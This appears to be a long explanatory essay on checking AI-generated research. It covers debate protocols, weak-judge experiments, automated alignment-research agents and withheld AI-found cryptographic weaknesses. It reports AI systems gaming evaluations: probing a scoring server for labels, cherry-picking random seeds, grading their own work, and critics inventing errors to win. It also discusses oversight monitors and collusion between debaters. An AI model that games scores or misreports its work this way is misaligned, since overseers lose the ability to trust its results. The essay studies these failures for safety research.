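When an argument is too long to read in full, a reviewer who checks a random part will probably miss a single bad step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting an opponent choose what to check. One AI system defends an answer, another disputes it, and a human judge decides which wins. The opponent wins by exposing an error, so it has a reason to point the judge to one.

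In the simplest version, both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never hears the full list of reasons for and against each place.

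Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two equally strong players finish the game and then count the score.

Debate was designed mainly for training AI systems. The systems learn from many judged debates and can then answer questions without holding one. A reviewer could also run a debate about a single research claim, but an occasional wrong verdict does much more harm there than in training.

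### Narrowing a claim to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting prime numbers. Suppose a defender claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024. There are 172, and the defender has wrongly included 923. The judge doesn't know this and doesn't want to test 1,024 numbers.

The defender first has to give a separate count for each half of the range, and claims 97 for the numbers below 512 and 76 for the rest. The judge checks that these add up to 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too. The critic picks the upper half, the defender splits that half in two, and so on.

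| Disputed range | Defender's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 896 to 959 | 9 | 8 |
| 896 to 927 | 4 | 3 |
| 912 to 927 | 2 | 1 |
| 920 to 927 | 1 | 0 |
| 920 to 923 | 1 | 0 |
| 922 to 923 | 1 | 0 |
| 923 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, only 923 is left. The critic says it equals 13 × 71, and the judge multiplies the two numbers and rules against the defender. The judge has done ten additions and one multiplication. A random sample of ten of the 1,024 numbers would have included 923 only about 1% of the time.

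The advantage grows with the size of the claim. A range of about a trillion (2^40) numbers takes only 40 splits. If the defender's total is right, the defender can give correct counts at every split, and a critic who disputes one loses when the judge checks the last number.

Debaters can split a long proof in a similar way. The defender states what the first half establishes. The critic then disputes either that the first half establishes it or that the conclusion follows from it.

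### What the method takes for granted

The critic has to know which half is wrong at every split. This is easy with prime numbers, because a computer can count them in any short range.

The judge must also be able to check that the parts support the whole. In the example, this takes one addition. In a research paper, it may be hard to tell whether five lemmas together imply the theorem. If so, the dispute can't narrow until somebody settles that question.

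The judge must answer the last question correctly, so the answer has to be something the judge can observe or work out. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is not useful if the coin is never revealed.

Finally, the two systems have to disagree. If both are copies of a model that mistakes 923 for a prime, the critic will find nothing to dispute and the wrong total will go uncorrected. The two might also cooperate to mislead the judge, though the rules discourage this by making one side's gain the other's loss.

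Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. They do prove a mathematical analogue. A judge with limited computing time can handle the class of problems called NP by checking proposed answers directly. If the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

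The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose those pixels.

### When neither side can find the error

In the prime example, suppose the critic has a published table showing that the total should be 172 but can't tell which half is wrong. It has to guess at each of the ten splits, so its chance of reaching 923 is 1 in 1,024, the same as if the judge had tested one number at random.

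*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported that this kind of failure kept appearing when people debated physics questions before human judges. The debater defending the wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew where the argument failed. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

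Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a public 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. At least one of these two claims about X is false, but an honest critic can't say which, because a reliable way to tell would be enough to factor the number.

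The judge can't require the critic to find the error, because a dishonest critic can make the same vague complaint about a sound argument. Checking a few steps can't distinguish a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is also correct. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that a failure to find factors means little. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

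Honest arguments were also difficult to judge. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any final step was roughly 100% versus 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, and people are rarely that well calibrated.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is short enough for random checking to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. A long proof in which every step matters meets neither condition.

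### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error. The defender, now called the prover, has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

Each round has four steps:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
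2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The protocol compares these with the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim. The prover gains if the two are inconsistent and it correctly predicted whether the earlier figure was too high or too low. It loses if it predicted the wrong direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

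In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The rewards grow each round, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early on loses more when it is caught than it had gained.

In the RSA example, the estimator can give each of the prover's two statements a 50% chance of being true but no chance that both are true, which is consistent with its view that the number isn't prime. To gain, the prover has to pick a statement and correctly claim that 50% is too high or too low. The false argument fails without anyone finding the false statement, because the prover can't locate the factors either. Its guesses are wrong as often as they are right, so it gains nothing on average.

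Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it can break its claim into suitable subclaims and answer all of them. They also prove that for any prover that often gives wrong answers, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's reward low without needing much more computing power than the prover has. The power required includes a factor that grows from 64 for two subclaims per round to about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

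### The stability condition

The guarantee for honest provers holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear. ρ is therefore 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, however many studies there are.

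A proof with 1,000 essential steps fails if any one of them is wrong. Suppose exactly one is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Each step then has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000.

Stability also determines how much work the protocol saves. Over d rounds, training needs roughly ρ^d debates before the rewards carry a useful signal. A critic that guesses where to look among q subclaims in each round needs about q^d. For a proof split into halves, ρ and q are both 2, so ten rounds take about 1,000 debates either way. The protocol therefore saves little or nothing on a proof where every step matters, but it can save much more on a conclusion that many pieces of evidence support independently.

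If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false claim. They suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for less exact ones.

The guarantees apply to average rewards over many questions, so the verdict in any single debate could still be wrong. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Constructing it by the proof's procedure would require the true answers at every step, so the procedure can't be run, and training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

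An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

### From hidden texts to visible evidence

Most experiments test whether hearing from an opponent helps a weak judge, which is a simpler question than whether debate can narrow a dispute to one step. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

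*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of AI assistance without an opposing debater. People who chatted with an unreliable AI model while answering difficult questions did much better than either the model or people working alone.

Early debate experiments used questions about long texts. Short debates didn't help human judges in 2022, but later studies found gains when the debaters could see the text and the judge couldn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not raise it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform simply asking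 the weak judge.

When the judge can't see the text, debate may help mostly because debaters quote useful passages. Someone reviewing a research claim usually has the whole paper and needs help deciding whether the claim is right, so experiments where the judge can see everything are more relevant.

### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

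Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful. When the researchers asked about a related subject instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They say the benefit carried over, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

Even the main result is modest. People who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of their 16-point gain may also reflect a low starting point, since the debate group began ten points below the consultancy group. After the intervention, the two groups differed by only about nine points.

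Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is probably the most practical finding for reviewing research, because a journal or standards body can ask several people. However, 65% accuracy is far too low for accepting a proof or rejecting a cipher.

AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. No method of combining several AI judges produced a significant gain.

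### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic is useful. They gave AI models 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. All three could see the problem and the solution.

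The table compares debate with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns cover only the transcripts that the researchers reviewed, and show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Strong model | Judge | Change in judge's score, in points | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
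|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

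In the successful pairs, judges also accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct ones about as often as before. A reviewer facing hundreds of plausible AI-written proofs would benefit most from this kind of improvement.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairs and had no measurable effect on the score. For problems like these, a reviewer could get most of the benefit by asking for one independent critique and checking it. The result is weak evidence about narrowing, because a programming solution is short enough for a good critic to identify the fault directly, while a proof of 1,000 steps might take many more rounds.

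Some judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they argue. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The stronger judges probably learned something from the conflict itself. Cooperation also offers less protection against a mistake both models share, because the answer they agree on is only as good as their shared beliefs.

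### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models train against a weak judge for a long time. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or the critic. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

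With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and the model's accuracy didn't collapse. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, although this amounts to only 2 percentage points. Avoiding the collapse matters more, because nobody knows the correct answers to real research questions, so nobody can tell when to stop training.

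The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the model's solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

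When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the model answer the critic helped with this weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the normal one.

In another test, a critic trained to recognise correct solutions learned to do so accurately, but it improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the weak judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore be able to tell that a proof is wrong but unable to persuade the judge.

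### How the gap in ability matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured general ability with Elo, a rating system from chess, using scores from a public website where people compare AI models' answers. A 400-point gap means people should prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times as often as the weaker model's.

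They then had models of different strengths play four games that imitate oversight. In the debate game, two models argued over three rounds and a third judged them. The other games involved finding a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, spotting a deliberate flaw in a program, and containing an AI system in a simulated crisis. They used the results to estimate the overseer's chance of success at a gap of 400 points.

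| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but guessing almost never wins those. These figures allow for a chain of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, and use the number of links that gives the best result. Every link has to hold, so five links that each hold 90% of the time all hold only 59% of the time.

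The trend within the debate game is more encouraging. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters didn't win more often. This suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile even if the debaters improve too. On another set of questions, however, stronger judges had almost no advantage. The website's ratings reflect what people like as well as what models can do, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern.

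### What a debate about the AES attack could settle

Many of the claims about the seven-round AES attack would suit a debate. The argument that the right guess produces a match is ordinary algebra, so a critic could dispute it line by line. The estimate of how much computation the attack needs is a long calculation, but a dispute about it could narrow to a single figure. For example, a critic could point to the line where Nasr and Carlini divide the processor cycles of one version of a program by the lookups of another, and a judge could confirm the error in minutes without understanding the rest of the attack.

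The assumption about wrong keys is much harder to settle by debate. The claimed speed depends on a rate of accidental matches far too low for any published test to measure. If a debate narrowed to this point, the defender could cite the tests and the extrapolation from shorter fingerprints, and the critic could reply that nobody has measured the whole fingerprint. Both would be right, and the judge would have no smaller step to check that could settle the dispute.

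A critic could win if it knew of a specific defect that a judge could confirm by rerunning a published measurement, such as the defect in the earlier ratio fingerprint. But a critic might not have found that defect by argument alone, and a second copy of the same model might well have accepted the mistaken estimate. The critic should therefore be able to run experiments.

Prover-estimator debate wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the protocol ends with a human judgement that is supposed to be correct, and no human knows the true rate of accidental matches. An estimator could give the assumption an 80% chance of being true, and neither the prover nor the judge could show that the figure should be higher or lower. Stability is a lesser obstacle, because an argument with six essential parts has a ρ of only 6.

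A judge could decide a narrower claim, that the attack takes about 2^90 encryptions if wrong guesses give random-looking lists. This claim depends on algebra and arithmetic, which a debate can break into small steps. If the claim omitted the condition, a critic who knows of no error in the calculation could still win the debate by casting doubt on the assumption about wrong guesses.

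## Automated alignment researchers, whose small-scale result was tried at larger scale

Nobody can run the seven-round AES attack at full size, but researchers can often develop a machine-learning method on a small model and then try it on a larger one. In an experiment Anthropic reported in April 2026, AI agents found a method for training a small model, and the method scored more than four times as high as the best human attempt. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, they measured no clear improvement.

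### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong AI model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of the weak model's labels are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to perform as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

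Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

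The best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They ran their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

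Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored lower, at almost triple the human score.

The comparison with people is loose because the human researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. Anthropic also says the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because a single number measures success.

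### Other datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues had held out two other datasets, in which the student judges whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. They applied two of the agents' methods to these datasets, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

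The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by comparing the label with the untrained student's preference. It trains the student on the corrected labels, then uses the improved student to correct them again. The best version raised the score by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

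The method tried on Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, and Wen and colleagues report no trial on that model of the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic calls the 0.78 method the agents' "most effective method" in its announcement, but Wen and colleagues call it only one of the top-performing ideas. The Decoder ran a headline saying that the results "vanished in production", which goes too far, since the evidence is one trial in which one method showed no measurable gain.

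Wen and colleagues think they asked the large model for its preferences too crudely. It had to answer A or B in a single token, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suggest letting the model reason first, but they haven't tested this. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show which change mattered.

A small test of one component might have predicted the problem. Before training anything, the researchers could have measured how often the untrained model's preferences were right on the production data, and how strong they were. A method that depends on those preferences is unlikely to work if they carry almost no information.

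### High scores without a solution

The agents also raised the score in several ways without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models made more mistakes.

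Agents also exploited the scoring server. An agent could learn the correct label for a test example by changing its prediction and checking whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Some also trained the same method with many random seeds (the starting numbers that make runs differ) and kept the result that happened to score highest.

All of these entries would have passed an automatic check of their scores. The server compares predictions with correct labels, so a copied label scores as well as one the student has learned to predict. A second test set, which came from a different source for mathematics and used harder problems for code, didn't expose these shortcuts either. This is unsurprising, since the most common answer to a problem is likely to be right in many test sets.

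Picking the best of many runs can greatly inflate a method's score. If its PGR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 150 runs would score about 0.13 above the method's average on that test by chance alone.

The researchers had removed the labels from the agents' workspaces and balanced the data to prevent shortcuts, but none of them predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still used the same tricks.

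Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Detecting them required looking at how each method produced its predictions, because the gaming wasn't visible in the scores. But neither account describes a systematic search, so some gamed entries may have been missed.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit without limit to the test set used for the reported result, so they were choosing methods partly by luck. The score of 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the best method works, although adjusting the method's settings for that dataset may have raised the score.

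Agents seem to game scores much more often when they control more of the research. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks without suggesting that they cheat. The models gamed the evaluation in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working program. On one task, every model that attempted it graded itself with an evaluation it had built.

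The gaming often started late. Of the 51 runs where the researchers could identify its first sign, 30 showed it in the final third, so a reviewer who stopped reading halfway would miss the gaming in most of the 51. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the measurements outside the agent's control and recomputing results independently, on data chosen to expose likely tricks.

### From small to large without a theory

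Cryptanalysts also argue from small systems to large ones, but they usually have a formula that connects the two. Nasr and Carlini could predict the rate of false matches on their toy cipher, compare it with the measured rate, and apply the same kind of calculation to AES. The theorem for HAWK covers every size. Such formulas can rest on false assumptions, as the XSL attack showed, but a checker can at least see from them which assumptions to test.

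No comparable formula predicts a training method's PGR on a larger model, so a score of 0.97 with a 4-billion-parameter student doesn't imply any particular score with a student ten times the size. There is also no agreed unit, like the number of encryptions, for comparing the two results. Wen and colleagues report the Sonnet 4 result as a change in points and give no PGR, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.78 remained at the larger scale.

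A change of scale can even reverse a finding. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. It then moved to a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds.

| Training technique | Small model, 10 classes | Larger model, 100 classes |
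|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which blends pairs of training images | Better without it, by 0.68 points | Better with it, by 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing, which makes the target answers less certain | Better without it, by 0.13 points | Better with it, by 0.30 points |

The agent carried its old choices over to the larger model and rechecked them only after a person prompted it to. The paper attributes these reversals to the number of classes, so model size may not be the cause. It recommends treating such findings as "locally valid", recording the conditions where each one held, and retesting the most important ones when the conditions change.

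Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject good methods. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on showing the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed on their small models. They think such ideas might work on more capable ones. An agent that tests only on small models would discard these ideas before anyone tried them on larger ones.

Machine-learning researchers have one big advantage over cryptanalysts in that they can often run the larger trial. The result on Sonnet 4 was disappointing, but it was a direct measurement of how the method performed at larger scale.

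That advantage disappears in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, both to score the student and to find its best possible accuracy. People supervising a system on questions that nobody could answer reliably would have no such labels, so they would have to trust that a method tested on easier questions also worked on the harder ones.

### A redesigned experiment

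In August 2026, a team that included two of the original researchers published a follow-up with much stronger protection against gaming, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The team asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

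The agents now had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each behaviour completely hidden from the agents.

Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The evaluator scored only what the monitors had approved.

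The gains carried over much better this time. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

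This is good evidence that varied tests help, but it covers only a modest range of model sizes. The biggest step was from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. In separate runs, the researchers had agents work directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, for a week each, so they didn't need to extrapolate. This takes more computing power, but it tests the method on the model people want to improve.

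Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each reported score is the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates it. They also monitored for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that an AI monitor recognised, often from the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

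The team also tried the approach on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version. But the agent was optimising for Petri, which had been an independent test in the main experiment, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it looks. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index, so the test provides little evidence about supervising a far more capable system.

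The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and said the methods preserved the models' general abilities. The later version dropped "reliably", limited the title to "well-characterized" failures, and said the methods "largely" preserved those abilities.

### What remains for people to do

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. People would choose the models, data and measurements, and agents would search for methods that do well on them. Anthropic adds that people still need to inspect the results and the methods. For now, this inspection takes the researchers far less time than inventing the methods would. They expect that to change if training rewards only the final score, because agents may then produce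 ideas that people can't follow.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the work left to people is also the hardest to check. They cite the weak-to-strong experiment as a case where people set the measure and agents optimise for it. People still have to judge whether a higher score means better behaviour outside the test, and they may be systematically wrong. Validating the measure would require either evaluating the real task, which people can't do, or a reliable theory of how results generalise, which nobody has yet.

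They also warn about combining many results that share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were false, that chance is at least 10%. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce studies faster than anyone can check for those shared assumptions.

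Chen and colleagues answer part of this objection by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they wrote "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

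Agents have done much worse on research without a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

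The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. The agents' mistakes still matter to anyone judging small experiments. The agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems before the papers were submitted, but the agents mostly added caveats and didn't run better experiments.

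## Cryptographic findings whose details are withheld

The claims examined so far came with something outsiders could read or run, or at least a promise to publish it. In December 2026, two AI companies announced cryptographic findings without naming the systems involved or releasing a paper, a program or a recovered key. Outsiders can judge these findings only by what the companies and governments say and do about them.

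### The statements of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's published lattice papers are unrelated to these findings.

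The companies have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as they had planned.

The US government had mentioned the discoveries three days earlier, in a joint statement from the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. After consulting those companies, they judged that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Read literally, this does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one later.

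On the same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its announcement, the agency called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This account is hard to reconcile with the companies' own statement, so outsiders can't tell how finished the work is.

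### How strong the public evidence is

The government's response is probably the best evidence that the labs found something real. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the US. Breaking codes is part of the agency's job, so it would probably have noticed if the findings were plainly wrong before it mentioned them in public. UK officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to a news report that Tsai quotes. But the three US agencies don't claim to have reproduced the findings, and officials in both countries may be relying on the same briefing.

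The advice to migrate is weaker evidence than the sentence about discoveries, because the government already wanted people to migrate. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up migration. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's advice came 30 days before an existing deadline, after which new purchases for national security systems must resist quantum attacks.

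The labs' plan to replace their own cryptography is good evidence that they believe their findings, though not that the findings are correct. Replacing cryptography throughout a large company takes money and engineers' time, and a company that only wanted attention could have just issued a statement. However, the migration is still only a plan, and the companies haven't published what it will cost. They might also have moved early without knowing of a specific weakness, if they expected someone's AI to find one soon. Google had already set itself a 2029 deadline for migrating because of quantum computers.

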